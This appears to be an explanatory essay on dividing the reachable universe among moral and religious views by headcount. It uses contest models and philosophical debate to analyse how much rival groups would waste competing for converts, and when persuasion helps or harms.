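# Competing for converts when shares of the future follow the number of adherents

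## What does it mean to divide the future by counting who holds each view?

A headcount rule divides resources among moral and religious views in proportion to the number of people who hold each one. Writers on the long-term future have proposed such rules, or equivalent ones, for dividing the matter and energy beyond the solar system. If half of humanity held a view, half of the galaxies within reach would be used as that view recommends. Anyone who changed their mind would shift a share of these resources to their new view, so a group that wanted a larger share would have a reason to seek converts.

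### Why divide space at all?

*If the stars were given out today* uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the affectable universe (everything that people or machines setting out from Earth could still influence) contains about 20 billion galaxies, and assumes that each has 100 billion stars. If ten billion people shared these equally, each would get about two galaxies, or 200 billion stars.

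People can have reason to want more than one galaxy, even though nobody needs two for comfort. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a critique of one allocation scheme, points out that a bigger mansion soon stops being worth much more than a smaller one, while extra years of life keep their value. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times the usable energy of one, so they could sustain conscious experience for roughly a thousand times as long. A utilitarian who wants the universe to contain as much happiness as possible and a believer who wants it full of worship have the same reason to want more.

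The subject has also come to seem less remote. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a policy scenario from July 2026, Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and their co-authors write that AI companies will probably build systems smarter than humans within one to ten years. Such systems could make space settlement happen much sooner. In its essay *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists delaying decisions about space governance among the ways to keep civilisation's options open. Even with a delay, someone would eventually have to decide who gets what.

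If nobody decides how to divide the future, whoever arrives first keeps what they can defend. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes how rival settlers could then race to claim as much as possible, and might burn up the energy of whole stars to push their probes slightly closer to the speed of light. The race would favour settlers with "locust" values, who care only about acquiring and consuming. It is unclear how much energy the race would waste, because nobody knows whether a settler could harvest most of a star's energy quickly enough to use it this way.

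Alternatively, a single view could determine the whole future. Forethought mentions two versions. In one, a wave of machines converts all matter into "hedonium", which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In the other, a single wise AI makes every important decision in every star system. Either might be very good if the view in charge were correct. But if it were mistaken, no part of the universe would be put to better use, and everyone who expected to lose would have reason to fight beforehand.

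A division avoids some of this because people with rival views often want different things. In *Afterwards*, a short story on the website for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, humanity debates for a long time before settling space. No argument convinces everyone, and people sort themselves into three clusters: a loose anarcho-socialist alliance interested in art, science and new Earths; hedonists who upload their minds and set off to explore bliss; and ecologists who stay home to restore the planet. The ecologists have no use for distant galaxies, and the hedonists don't mind waiting billions of years to reach theirs. The story's preferences are invented and were chosen to fit together. Two groups that each wanted every galaxy would gain less from a peaceful split, though they would still avoid the losses of a fight.

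### The rule, and two other ways to set the shares

Let n_i be the number of people who hold view i, and let N be the number of people counted. The headcount rule is then

share of view i = n_i / N

Suppose ten billion people each hold one of three views. Five billion are worshippers, who want the universe to praise God, three billion are hedonists, and two billion are conservationists. The worshippers get 50% of the resources, the hedonists 30% and the conservationists 20%. If there are 20 billion galaxies, that makes ten, six and four billion. If half a billion hedonists become worshippers before the count, the split becomes 55%, 25% and 20%, and a billion galaxies go to the worshippers instead of the hedonists.

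The formula doesn't specify whether small children count, or where to put people who have no settled view or who half believe two things. Leaving the undecided out of N raises everyone else's share. A group can also grow without converting anyone. One commenter on *Contra AI 2040* worried that people would clone themselves to win later rounds of an allocation, and its author replied that all the clones of one entity could count as that entity. The rule also counts people, not governments. If each state received space in proportion to its population and its ruler chose how to use it, a dictator's view would get a share based on subjects who had never endorsed it.

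Credence weighting instead gives each view a share equal to the probability that some decision-maker assigns to its being right. A decision-maker who gave the worshippers' view a probability of 20%, the hedonists' 50% and the conservationists' 30% would hand out four, ten and six billion galaxies, regardless of the census. Half a billion conversions would change nothing unless the decision-maker took them as evidence, and conversions won with bribes or threats are poor evidence that a view is right. It is hard to find a decision-maker whose probabilities the losing side would accept. Division by bargaining power doesn't need one, because each group gets roughly what it could secure by fighting or by refusing to cooperate. If the two billion conservationists controlled most of the world's computing power and launch sites, they might hold out for half. *If the stars were given out today* works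 through a similar case, in which the stars are divided by present wealth. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who has written about compromise between value systems, thinks weighting by power is unavoidable.

Tomasik has a point, since a group that could take more by force has little reason of its own to settle for n_i / N. The strong would have to consent to a headcount rule, whether out of principle, out of fear, or because the alternative looked worse for them too. But openly dividing the future by power has its own problem. *Contra AI 2040* reports a warning from the AI Futures Project's team that people who expect such a division will spend the years of fastest AI progress competing for power when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. Much the same worry applies to a headcount rule, except that groups would compete for followers instead of weapons and money.

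### Equal endowments come to the same thing

Few proposals mention counting how many people hold each view. The more common idea is to give every person an equal piece of the universe to use as they like. If everyone devotes their piece to the view they hold, each view gets the same share as it would from a count. With total resources R and N people, each person gets R / N, so the n_i people who hold view i together devote n_i × R / N to it, which is a share n_i / N of the whole.

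In MacAskill's story, humanity first agrees to leave alone any galaxy with at least a 1% chance of developing advanced life by itself, which protects a third of them. It divides the rest equally among twelve billion people, giving each a little over one galaxy. Humanity sets aside no galaxies for hedonism, but an enormous number end up devoted to it because a great many people become hedonists.

A view's share of the future matches its share of adherents exactly only while people keep their endowments and spend them on what they believe in. If someone cares mostly about their own family, they will spend their endowment on their family, and that share goes to the view "my family first". The match is also weakened by moral trade, an exchange between people with different moral views that each side judges an improvement. The hedonists in the story, for example, bargain for almost half of the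 most distant galaxies, which they value more than their neighbours do. After enough trade, a view's share of the galaxies may differ a good deal from its share of adherents. Even so, each new adherent with an unspent endowment adds that endowment to the cause.

The most detailed scheme of this sort is in *AI 2040*, whose full title includes "Plan A". The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance cover the later division of space. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the team left this material out of the main story because it feared that talk of which auction decides who gets how many galaxies would put off policymakers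 in Washington.

Under the epilogue's scheme, each person receives a tradable claim on roughly a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. The claims work like lottery tickets, so a ten-billionth is what a person gets on average. Luck matters a lot for a single person, since with a one-in-ten-billion chance at each of 20 billion galaxies, about one person in seven would win none. It hardly affects how the future is divided among views, because a view with a billion adherents would get almost exactly its expected tenth.

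Two features of the scheme depart from a pure headcount. According to *Contra AI 2040*, the epilogue includes a plan to reserve 10% of resources for people who have behaved altruistically. More importantly, owners may sell their claims for assets on Earth, and the epilogue accepts that wealthy buyers would end up controlling much of space. Shares would then depend on money as well as numbers, and a rich group could increase its share either by converting people or by buying their claims.

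The critic likens this to the privatisation of state companies in Russia after the Soviet Union fell, when ordinary people received shares, mostly sold them cheaply, and saw control pass to a few owners within a decade. The comparison is a fair warning about tradable claims, though sellers in the scenario would be far from poor. In Alexander's summary, a citizen's dividend reaches $1.6 million per person a year by 2035, and people with that income can afford to hold out for a good price. The space supplement suggests a waiting period before anyone may sell. The critic would forbid transfers altogether, as the law already does with human organs and most pension rights in the United States. A ban on sales would keep each view's share closer to its number of adherents. It would also leave conversion as the main way for a group to grow, since owners who could not sell a galaxy could still change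 their minds about what to do with it.

All of this assumes that somebody enforces the claims. The January 2026 essay *On owning galaxies* criticizes the assumption that property rights would survive superintelligence, and attributes it to a lack of imagination. If the essay is right, a headcount rule fails along with every other plan for sharing out space. The AI 2040 supplement suggests an enforcement mechanism, which Forethought has developed at more length. Every probe that leaves for another star would carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that stops the colony from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchman would stick to a narrow set of rules, and it considers how to allocate space resources very much an open question.

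### Why count heads?

The best reason to divide the future by headcount is that people have equal standing. A shepherd and a bank director each have one life and one conscience, and it is hard to explain to the shepherd why the director's idea of a good universe deserves a thousand times as large a share of the future. Counting heads gives them an equal say without anyone having to decide which of them is right.

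Counting each person's view equally gives the division some legitimacy, because people more readily tolerate an outcome they dislike when their own view counted as much as anyone else's. A settlement that may last for billions of years needs a great many people to tolerate it. The rule is also simple enough to explain in a paragraph to someone who has never read any philosophy, and checking the arithmetic takes no special wisdom. Credence weighting is harder to explain and to check.

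None of these reasons has much to do with truth. A headcount rule would give a popular view a large share even if the view were dreadful. The AI 2040 epilogue partly addresses this worry with universal rights that hold no matter who owns a galaxy. Such rights can rule out the worst uses of a share, but they do little to stop shares from being wasted on mistaken ideas of the good. Someone who thinks most people are badly wrong about morality will expect the rule to waste much of the future, and will have a strong motive to change people's minds while there is still time.

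### Ways of gaining an adherent

An adherent is a person counted as holding a given view at the time of the count. A woman who ticks "conservationist" on the form is an adherent of conservationism, even if she privately believes something else. A convert is a person who has moved from one counted view to another, for any reason or by any means. If the same woman later ticks "worshipper" instead, she is a convert.

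Persuasion is changing someone's view by communication, whether by good reasons or by other appeals. A neighbour who changes the woman's mind over several evenings of conversation has persuaded her, whether he used arguments for God's existence or stories about how happy his congregation is. Manipulation works by deceiving people, bypassing their reasoning or exploiting its weaknesses. For example, a preacher might invent a miracle, or time his visit for the week after her father's funeral because grief has made her suggestible. The two overlap, since the preacher who invents a miracle also uses communication to change her view.

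An inducement is a reward for adopting or declaring a view, such as a rent-free flat for registered worshippers. Coercion is the use of force or threats to make someone adopt or declare a view, as when an employer threatens to dismiss anyone who doesn't register as a worshipper. Both can lead people to declare a view they don't hold. A census taker sees only the declaration, so a frightened employee adds one to n_i in the formula, just as a sincere believer does.

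Few writers have studied the competition for converts directly. Most of the relevant work comes from activists asking how much good it does to spread their values, economists modelling contests for a fixed prize, scholars of religion, and lawyers deciding when influence over another person's mind goes too far.

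## Why does the rule reward conversion, and how much would groups spend?

Under a headcount rule, a hedonist who becomes a worshipper moves one person's share of the total resources, R / N, from the hedonists to the worshippers. The conversion adds nothing to the total, but the worshippers have paid for missionaries, the hedonists have probably paid to stop their members leaving, and neither group gets that money or time back. Economists would call this a conversion race, in which rival groups spend resources to gain or keep adherents because each group's share depends on how many it has.

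### What one convert is worth

Toby Ord estimates that 20 billion galaxies are reachable, which is 2.5 for each of the roughly eight billion people now alive. A missionary who wins ten converts over a career therefore moves 25 galaxies from other causes to her own.

Under a headcount rule, each convert brings a group the same gain, whatever the group's size. A group that already has 90% of humanity still gains 2.5 galaxies from each person it converts, whereas a political party with a safe majority gains little from one more voter. The group would stop recruiting only when the remaining people became too expensive to persuade, or when it had no use for more galaxies.

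Some new adherents bring less than R / N. Suppose the count leaves out people with no settled view, and a group with n adherents persuades one of them to join. Both n and N rise by one, so the group's share rises by

(n + 1) / (N + 1) − n / N = (N − n) / (N(N + 1))

which is close to (1 − n / N) / N. A group with half of all adherents gains only about half as much from an undecided person as from a rival's adherent. Large groups would therefore rather poach from each other, while a tiny sect would hardly care where its recruits came from. Groups would also spend on keeping the members they have, because talking a wavering member out of leaving saves R / N.

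### Two groups and a contested pool

Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys the models economists use for lawsuits, lobbying, wars and other situations in which people spend resources fighting over a prize. The best known model, which Gordon Tullock published in 1980, fits a conversion race fairly well.

Suppose that two groups compete. Most people's views are firm, but M of the N people counted could still change theirs before the count. These people are the contested pool, and they are worth V = R × M / N. One group spends x on persuasion, the other spends y, and each wins a fraction of the pool equal to its fraction of the total effort. In many uses of the model, x / (x + y) is the chance of winning an indivisible prize, but as Corchón points out, one can equally treat it as the fraction of a prize that each side receives. The first group's net gain is then

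V × x / (x + y) − x

An extra unit of spending brings in V × y / (x + y)², which is the derivative of the first term. The group should keep spending until this falls to 1, since beyond that point an extra unit costs more than it wins. The other group does the same calculation and stops when V × x / (x + y)² falls to 1. Both conditions can hold only if x = y, and putting that into either of them gives

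x = y = V / 4

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own spending.

Suppose R = 100 and N = 100, so that each person is worth one unit. Each group has 30 committed adherents, and the other 40 people are open to persuasion (V = 40). Each group spends 10 units, wins 20 people and finishes with 50% of the resources. If neither had spent anything and the persuadable people had split evenly, each group would also have finished with 50%. The competition therefore used up 20 units, a fifth of the total, without changing either group's share.

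Neither group can do better by changing its spending alone. If one cut its spending to 5 while its rival stayed at 10, it would win only 13.3 people, and its net gain from the pool would fall from 10 to 8.3. If it raised its spending to 15, it would win 24 people, for a net gain of 9. If it spent nothing, it would save 10 units but lose the 20 people it would have won. Corchón notes that everyone in a contest between equals would be better off if somebody banned it.

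More groups make the total loss larger. With k equal groups, each spends V(k − 1) / k², for a combined loss of V(k − 1) / k. Five groups competing for the same 40 people would spend 6.4 each, less than each group spent when there were two, but their combined loss would be 32. As k grows, the combined loss approaches the value of the whole pool. The world has far more than five religions and moral outlooks, though many are too small or too uninterested in converts to compete seriously.

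The loss also depends on how many people are persuadable and how strongly they respond. If everyone were persuadable, the pool would be all 100 people, and two groups would spend 25 each, losing half of the total value. In Tullock's general formula, each side's spending is raised to a power e before the shares are worked out, and a low e means that extra spending achieves little. Two groups then spend e × V / 4 each, where V is the value of the pool. Lowering e from 1 to 0.5 halves the waste, and if people ignored persuasion, the groups would spend nothing on it. Better persuasion technology could both enlarge the pool and raise e, which is one reason to care how persuasive AI systems are.

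### Would people behave like this?

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, show what kind of audience would justify the assumption that the pool splits in exact proportion to spending. They model a court that hears evidence from two parties, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and sides with whichever party it thinks is more likely to be right. The parties don't know which way the court leaned beforehand, and they treat every starting probability as equally likely. Each party's chance of winning then equals its share of the evidence.

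The same arithmetic applies to a crowd. Suppose the 40 undecided people range evenly from near-certain worshippers to near-certain hedonists, and the worshippers produce twice as much evidence as the hedonists. Everyone who started with more than a one-in-three belief in worship, two-thirds of the pool, then becomes a worshipper. If instead all 40 people were exactly undecided and both groups knew it, the side with slightly more evidence would win all of them, so both groups would have reason to spend more.

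The court in this model takes evidence at face value, without considering who paid for it. Skaperdas and Vaidya think this is a reasonable approximation for juries and for much advertising. It seems less reasonable for someone who opens the door to missionaries and knows why they have come. The formula is also hard to believe when one group spends nothing, because a single leaflet from the other would then win all 40 people.

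Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, measured how much people spend when they compete for shares of a prize. They randomly paired 144 Purdue University students in each round to compete for 100 tokens. Each additional unit of effort cost more than the last, and the results depended partly on luck. Students chose an average effort of 45.2, while the theory predicted 34.6. When luck played a larger part, they chose 42.4, while the theory predicted 31.1.

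The waste exceeded the prediction by more than these figures suggest, because the extra effort was the expensive part. Two students who spent nothing would have taken home 50 tokens each. In the version with less luck, the theory predicted that students would take home 38.0 tokens on average, but they took home 27.1. They therefore wasted about 23 tokens each, nearly twice the predicted 12.

Several other experiments with proportional prizes, which left out luck, found spending close to what the theory predicts, as Cason and colleagues acknowledge. So V / 4 isn't necessarily an underestimate. But nearly 60% of the Purdue students paid to compete against an anonymous stranger for a prize of zero, apparently because they liked winning. People competing over the fate of the universe may care even more about winning, so they could easily spend more than the model predicts.

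### When one side persuades more cheaply

Now suppose the worshippers can achieve the same persuasive effect as the hedonists at a third of the cost, perhaps because they have better software or a message that is easier to like. True views and flattering views might both have this kind of advantage.

If a unit of persuasion costs the first group c1 and the second group c2, the first group wins c2 / (c1 + c2) of the pool in equilibrium. If the worshippers' cost is a third of the hedonists', the worshippers win three-quarters of the pool, or 30 people to the hedonists' 10, and finish with 60% of everything.

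Both sides still spend 7.5 each, but the worshippers' spending produces three times as much persuasion. The total loss falls from 20 to 15 because both sides have less reason to keep spending when the contest is lopsided. The hedonists gain little from fighting a stronger opponent, and the worshippers are already winning.

After costs, the worshippers have 52.5 units and the hedonists have 32.5. The worshippers would have had only 50 units without a race, so they would have no selfish reason to support a ban. In general, a group that wins a fraction p of the pool keeps p² × V after paying for its persuasion. This is more than the V / 2 it would get from a peaceful split only if p is above about 71%, which requires its costs to be below about 41% of its rival's. Corchón derives the same threshold for two contestants who have equal costs but value the prize differently. The one who values it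 more does better than under a peaceful split only if they value it at least 2.4 times as much as their rival does. Both groups would therefore be better off without the race unless one of them had a large advantage in persuasion.

### How much could groups afford?

At the real scale, no group could spend V / 4. If 40% of humanity were open to persuasion, the contested pool would be worth eight billion galaxies, and each of two groups would want to spend the equivalent of two billion, but nobody owns even one. All the world's assets today are worth something like $500 trillion, or about $25,000 for each reachable galaxy.

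Groups would therefore run out of money long before another dollar stopped being worth spending. Suppose each group in the worked case can raise only 1 unit instead of 10. After both have spent it, a group that spent one more unit would still gain nearly 7 units of the future. A group that cared only about the far future would sell its buildings, close its soup kitchens and put everything into recruitment, and its rival would have to do the same or lose most of the pool. This competition could waste a very large part of what people own today, though that would be a negligible part of the universe.

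Groups may have more to spend than it seems, because they could promise converts galaxies they haven't received yet. The worshippers might let each convert keep two of their 2.5 galaxies for private use if the other half-galaxy went to worship. Nobody would trust such an offer from a stranger today, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable. Competing offers would then push the convert's portion towards the full 2.5. This would be less wasteful than leafleting, since somebody would end up with the galaxies. But the census might then record a billion worshippers even though very little of their space went to worship.

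### Who has the strongest motive?

Groups will also differ in how much they want to win. On a linear view, twice the resources are twice as good, without limit. On a satiable view, a limited amount of resources can almost fully meet the view's aims. Most ordinary self-interested wants are satiable, and Forethought argues that as people become enormously rich, they will spend more and more on whichever of their wants fade most slowly as they are met. Those wants could still be selfish. For example, someone might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, or might collect galaxies as a hobby.

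In the contest model, caring more about the prize has the same effect on who wins as having lower costs. Suppose hedonists with a linear view compete against conservationists who already have most of what they need and value the pool a third as much. With equal costs, the hedonists spend 7.5, the conservationists spend 2.5, and the hedonists win three-quarters of the pool. If the conservationists had everything they wanted, they would spend nothing, and the hedonists would win the pool by spending almost nothing. A headcount rule would therefore tend to move resources towards linear views over time, whether or not those views were better. The conservationists might not mind much, especially if moral trade let them exchange distant galaxies for something closer to home.

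The most expensive races would be between two linear views. Forethought gives the example of two people who both care about worship but worship different deities. No single act of worship can serve both gods, so the two people have little to offer each other and strong reason to compete.

Satiable views can also produce fierce competitors. A sect that needs 5% of the future and has 1% would badly want the other 4%. And on some views there is a limit to how good things can get but not to how bad, a possibility Forethought takes seriously. A conservationist with such a view might need only the Milky Way for herself and still regard each distant galaxy full of suffering animals as a further disaster. She would then care as much as any hedonist about each convert to a view that would create such galaxies.

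The calculations so far treat each group as a single decision-maker. In practice, individual believers decide whether to spend time seeking converts, and most would prefer that somebody else did it, because they would be just as pleased with a universe full of worship whether or not they had helped. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that this problem is so severe in large groups that they put in less effort overall than small ones.

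Later work that Corchón reviews mostly contradicts Olson when the whole group can enjoy the prize at once. If each extra unit of effort is harder for a member than the last, the larger group makes more effort in total, though less per member. Olson's prediction can still hold when members must divide the prize, because each member of a large group gets less of it. A view's share of the future is mostly a prize that all its sincere adherents can enjoy together. However, someone who cares only about their own galaxy gains nothing from a neighbour's conversion and has no reason to spend anything on it.

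Some groups also overcome free-riding better than others. In *Turnout Across Democracies*, Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari assume that each citizen follows whatever rule would be best for their side if everyone on that side followed it. This may be too optimistic about voters in general, but it is close to what a church asks of its members when it teaches that each has a duty to preach. Under a headcount rule, faiths with such a duty would have an advantage over equally popular views whose adherents keep their opinions to themselves.

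### What would people compete for under other rules?

Other rules also reward competition. Under majority rule, for instance, the winning side would decide how to use all 100 units, including those that would otherwise go to the losing side's committed adherents. Forethought warns that a majority could ban things that matter little to it but a great deal to a minority. If two groups each had 30 committed adherents, and their chances of winning were proportional to their spending, each would spend 25 units. The total loss would be 50 units, compared with 20 under the headcount rule.

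But under majority rule, groups sometimes have no reason to compete. If 60 of 100 people are committed to one group, 10 to the other and 30 are undecided, the smaller group cannot win, so neither group has a reason to spend anything. Under a headcount rule, the 30 undecided people would still be worth competing for, and each group would spend 7.5.

Herrera and colleagues find a similar pattern in their model of elections. A party with a fraction v of the votes receives a fraction v^g / (v^g + (1 − v)^g) of the power. When g is 1, power is proportional to votes. When g is 3, a party with 40% of the votes gets about 23% of the power, and as g grows without limit, the larger party takes everything. The model is about how many supporters turn out to vote, not how many people convert, but the incentives are alike. Turnout is moderate under proportional power however lopsided the electorate is,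 while under winner-take-all it is very high when the sides are even and almost zero when they aren't.

For uneven electorates, turnout is highest under a rule somewhere between a pure headcount and pure majority rule. So when one view is clearly ahead, giving it a bonus on top of its proportional share could cause more competition than either pure rule would.

If shares followed wealth, a convert would add to a group's share in proportion to their wealth, so missionaries would focus on the rich. People would also compete by saving. Forethought describes how those who care about the distant future could gradually come to own much of the world, because they invest while others consume. They might also have more children, which would help under a headcount rule too, but that takes generations and the main decisions may come sooner. Saving would at least fund factories and hospitals. Corchón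 distinguishes contests that produce something useful, such as those for research prizes, from contests that don't, such as those over monopoly rights, and a race for wealth would include some of each.

If shares followed bargaining power instead, groups would focus on converting generals, heads of state and the people who run AI companies, because converting one of them could matter more than converting a million ordinary people. Groups would also build weapons, and some would make threats. Forethought imagines Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatening to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who does care, hands over resources. On views that weigh bad outcomes more heavily than good ones, the future could lose most of its value even if people carried out only a few such threats. Competing for converts through persuasion would waste effort, but it wouldn't normally require anyone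 to create what a rival most dreads.

Under credence weighting, missionaries would try to persuade the decision-maker whose probabilities set the shares, rather than the public. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, a court's final probability depends on the truth, the court's initial bias and how much each side spends. Suppose a decision-maker starts undecided between worship and hedonism, and each side's evidence increases in proportion to its spending. The facts favour the hedonists, so equal spending would leave the decision-maker 60% confident in hedonism. If the worshippers spend three times as much as the hedonists, the decision-maker ends up 67% confident in worship.

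The hedonists would respond. Corchón works out the equilibrium for two sides with equal costs when one has a built-in advantage like this. Both spend the same amount, so the advantage alone determines the result. With all 100 units at stake and odds of 60 to 40, each side spends 24 units, for a total of 48. The final split is 60:40, which they could have reached by spending 1 unit each. The loss is more than twice that in the headcount example, because the whole future now depends on a single undecided mind, whereas only 40 people in 100 were open to persuasion before.

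A real decision-maker could do better than the court in the model. If they knew the worshippers had paid for three times as much evidence, they could discount it accordingly, or they could refuse submissions and investigate independently. It should be easier to shield one person or committee from lobbyists than to shield eight billion people from missionaries, though one person or committee would also be easier to bribe.

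## Is competition for converts always harmful?

The contest model treats persuasion as pure loss because it leaves out the possibility that one view is better than the other, or that undecided people learn something from the missionaries. With 20 billion galaxies at stake, these omissions matter more than the resources spent on missionaries, since the views people hold when adherents are counted determine what happens to those galaxies.

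### Tomasik's argument for recruiting and Christiano's reply

In April 2013, Brian Tomasik argued that spreading one's values is often more important than preventing human extinction. One version of his calculation assumes a headcount rule. Suppose U of the N people trying to shape the future want to fill it with hedonium, and humanity has a probability P of surviving to settle space. If these people value a universe full of hedonium at 1 and any other universe at roughly 0, the future's expected value to them is P × U / N. Raising P by 1% does them as much good as raising U by 1%, so they should work on whichever is easier.

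Tomasik thought that a multi-million-dollar organisation would be lucky to improve humanity's chances by 0.1%, but that the same money might increase the number of hedonium's supporters by 1% to 10%, because there were so few of them. If there are 5,000 supporters, a 1% increase means recruiting 50 more.

The trouble with this reasoning is easier to see in numbers of converts. Each convert adds P / N to what the group can expect, however large the group is. A 0.1% improvement in humanity's chances adds 0.1% × P × U / N, so it is worth as much to the group as 0.1% × U converts. That is 50,000 converts for a group of 50 million, but only five for a group of 5,000. A sect of 5,000 that reasoned this way would rather recruit six people than improve humanity's chances by 0.1%. Its preference is less extreme if it sees some good in other people's futures. In one of Tomasik's examples, N is 500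 million and a universe without hedonium is a ten-thousandth as good as one full of it. The same improvement is then worth more to the sect, but still only about 55 converts.

Two months later, in *Against moral advocacy*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argued that changing society's long-term values would not be a particularly desirable goal even if it were possible, which he thought far-fetched. He starts from the fact that people with different values can each use their resources to enlarge either the total or their own share of it. He says they would all much prefer a world in which everyone enlarged the total. Both claims hold for the two groups in the contest model, unless one group can persuade people with far fewer resources than the other.

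His next step is more controversial, because competing for converts can be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each group does better by recruiting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither recruited. Christiano thinks there is often reason to hold back anyway. People who didn't yet know which group they would belong to would want everyone to work on the total. And someone who faced an exact copy of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate, since the copy would presumably make the same choice. Christiano believes that some of this reasoning holds when the other party is merely similar, and that it may apply even more strongly to groups than to individuals.

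Tomasik had doubted this in his original essay. He thought his own choice was too weakly connected to the choices of people with other values for his restraint to bring about theirs. He seems right about most real missionaries. If a worshipper quietly stops preaching, hedonists don't become more likely to stop unless they find out and decide to do the same.

Christiano's other reasons don't depend on an unusual theory of choice. One is that people get more help when they work on something most others approve of, and much of what altruists can achieve depends on that help. Another is that he gives some weight to what other people would want after reflection, even where he would want something different. These reasons should influence a moderate group, but they will hardly influence a believer who thinks the rival god doesn't exist and worshipping it is worthless.

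People who spread their values also risk spreading mistaken ones. In *On values spreading*, Dickens (2015) estimated that perhaps 99.9% of people had reflected on values less carefully than Dickens had. That would still leave about seven million people who had reflected just as carefully, and many of them disagree with Dickens. The essay favours work on extinction risk over spreading values, but without much confidence, because Dickens had believed the opposite about a month before starting to write it.

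Dickens also quotes Christiano's guess that persuading another 10% of the world to share his values would make the future less than 1% better through its effect on far-future values. If so, moral persuasion today has little long-term effect, good or bad. But under a headcount rule with permanent shares, another 10% of people at the count would mean another 10% of the universe.

Tomasik came to agree with much of Christiano's view. In a note at the top of his essay, he says he now disagrees with the essay insofar as it encourages people to compete in prisoner's dilemmas with many players. But he still defends giving people arguments and thought experiments that help them discover what they really care about. He thinks people should welcome such help, but that purely self-promotional efforts waste resources that could go to projects that benefit everyone.

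### What persuasion is good for

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for letting people try to change each other's minds in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that silencing a true opinion denies people the chance to correct a mistake, and that silencing a false one leaves them with a poorer understanding of why their own view is right, because beliefs that nobody challenges turn into dead dogma. More often, Mill thought, each side has part of the truth. He also insisted that people should hear an argument from someone who believes it and will do their utmost for it, as a sincere missionary would, because their own teachers will present it weakly.

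Mill admitted that free discussion often makes committed partisans more sectarian, but he thought it benefited calmer, more disinterested bystanders. In a conversion race, the bystanders are the people both groups are trying to convert. The 20 units that two groups spend competing for 40 people might therefore do some good, since the 40 people will have heard both sides from those who care most.

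In the small example, the race would justify its cost only if it improved the use of each undecided person's share by half, which a doorstep conversation is unlikely to do. At the real scale, however, the spending is so small compared with the value of the shares at stake that even a slight improvement in people's choices would justify it. By the same reasoning, a race that made people's choices slightly worse would do far more harm through those choices than through the money spent.

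Some moral disputes rest on factual mistakes that argument can correct. Forethought gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. One could persuade the other without either changing their values. A hedonist and a worshipper also disagree partly about a factual question, whether there is a God to worship. Forethought expects settling such questions to produce only limited agreement, and many people would still want different things even if they agreed on every fact.

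Persuasion also draws attention to neglected interests. As Dickens points out, chickens have an interest in not being tortured on factory farms, but they can't spread their values, so nobody can strike a deal with them. A headcount rule likewise gives animals no share of their own, so their interests can affect the division only if people come to care about them. A ban on persuasion would freeze concern for animals at its present level, and anyone who thinks that level is too low should be reluctant to support one.

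In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017), Tobias Baumann credits advocates with part of the rise of democracy, feminism and anti-racism, though it is hard to say how large a part. Slavery may have ended because abolitionists argued against it or because industrialisation made slaves less useful, and Baumann thinks that values and technology probably influenced each other. But even if arguments were only a small part of the cause, a headcount taken before they had spread would have given a large share of the future to people who accepted slavery.

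Baumann suggests separating two effects of advocacy: helping people towards the position they would endorse on reflection, and simply promoting one's own values. Only the second is unfair to other groups. This is close to Tomasik's revised view, and it seems to me the most useful distinction in the debate.

But Baumann goes further, claiming that even pure promotion leaves the two sides better off on balance unless their values are exact opposites. That is hard to accept under a headcount rule. Hedonists and worshippers have nothing against what the other group values, yet each conversion still gives one group galaxies that the other would have had.

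### Four ways to gain one adherent

Suppose the worshippers want to convert a dentist who is a hedonist. They could show her a sound argument that is new to her, which she discusses with her hedonist friends and cannot fault. They could pay her $10,000 to register as a worshipper. They could send her a convincing video of a miracle that never happened. Her landlord, a worshipper, could threaten to evict her unless she registers. If eight billion people are counted, each method moves the same 2.5 galaxies from the hedonists to the worshippers.

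In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik asks whether the listener would welcome the method. Many people are glad to change their minds because of evidence, logic or a clear thought experiment, so a persuader who uses these does them a service. They resist ominous music, smears and misleading images, and it isn't narrow-minded to do so. Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people, because he didn't want anyone killed. By this test, the dentist benefits if the argument persuades her but is harmed if the fake miracle does, because she would be furious to learn why she now sincerely wants a universe full of worship.

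The test gives odd results for people who don't want to hear any argument. Tomasik imagines a farmer, Joe, who believes Black Americans should be slaves and doesn't want to change his mind. Tomasik concludes that persuading Joe otherwise, even by purely intellectual means, technically harms him. Perhaps it does, but the people Joe would enslave have much more at stake in the conversation than he does. Whether persuasion is legitimate can't depend only on whether the listener wants to be left alone.

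The payment is easier to defend than the deception. If the dentist cares little about distant galaxies, she and the worshippers both benefit, as they would from any other sale. But the census now records a belief that she doesn't hold, and the hedonists have lost 2.5 galaxies without anyone answering their arguments. The threat can't be defended as mutually beneficial, since it leaves her worse off, and it may also frighten her neighbours into keeping quiet. Hedonists can't count on the truth to win eventually, either. Mill called the claim that truth always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood, and observed that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and was put down each time.

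Since the rule gives the same share for a convert won by any of the four methods, a group that cares only about its share will choose whichever costs least. Suppose a convert won by honest argument takes $5,000 of a missionary's time, because most listeners are unmoved, while a convert won by fake miracles costs $20. A million dollars then buys either 200 converts by argument, which earn the group 500 galaxies, or 50,000 by fraud, which earn it 125,000. A scrupulous group would have to accept a shrinking share or find a way to stop its rivals from cheating.

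### Why a rewarded count becomes a worse measure

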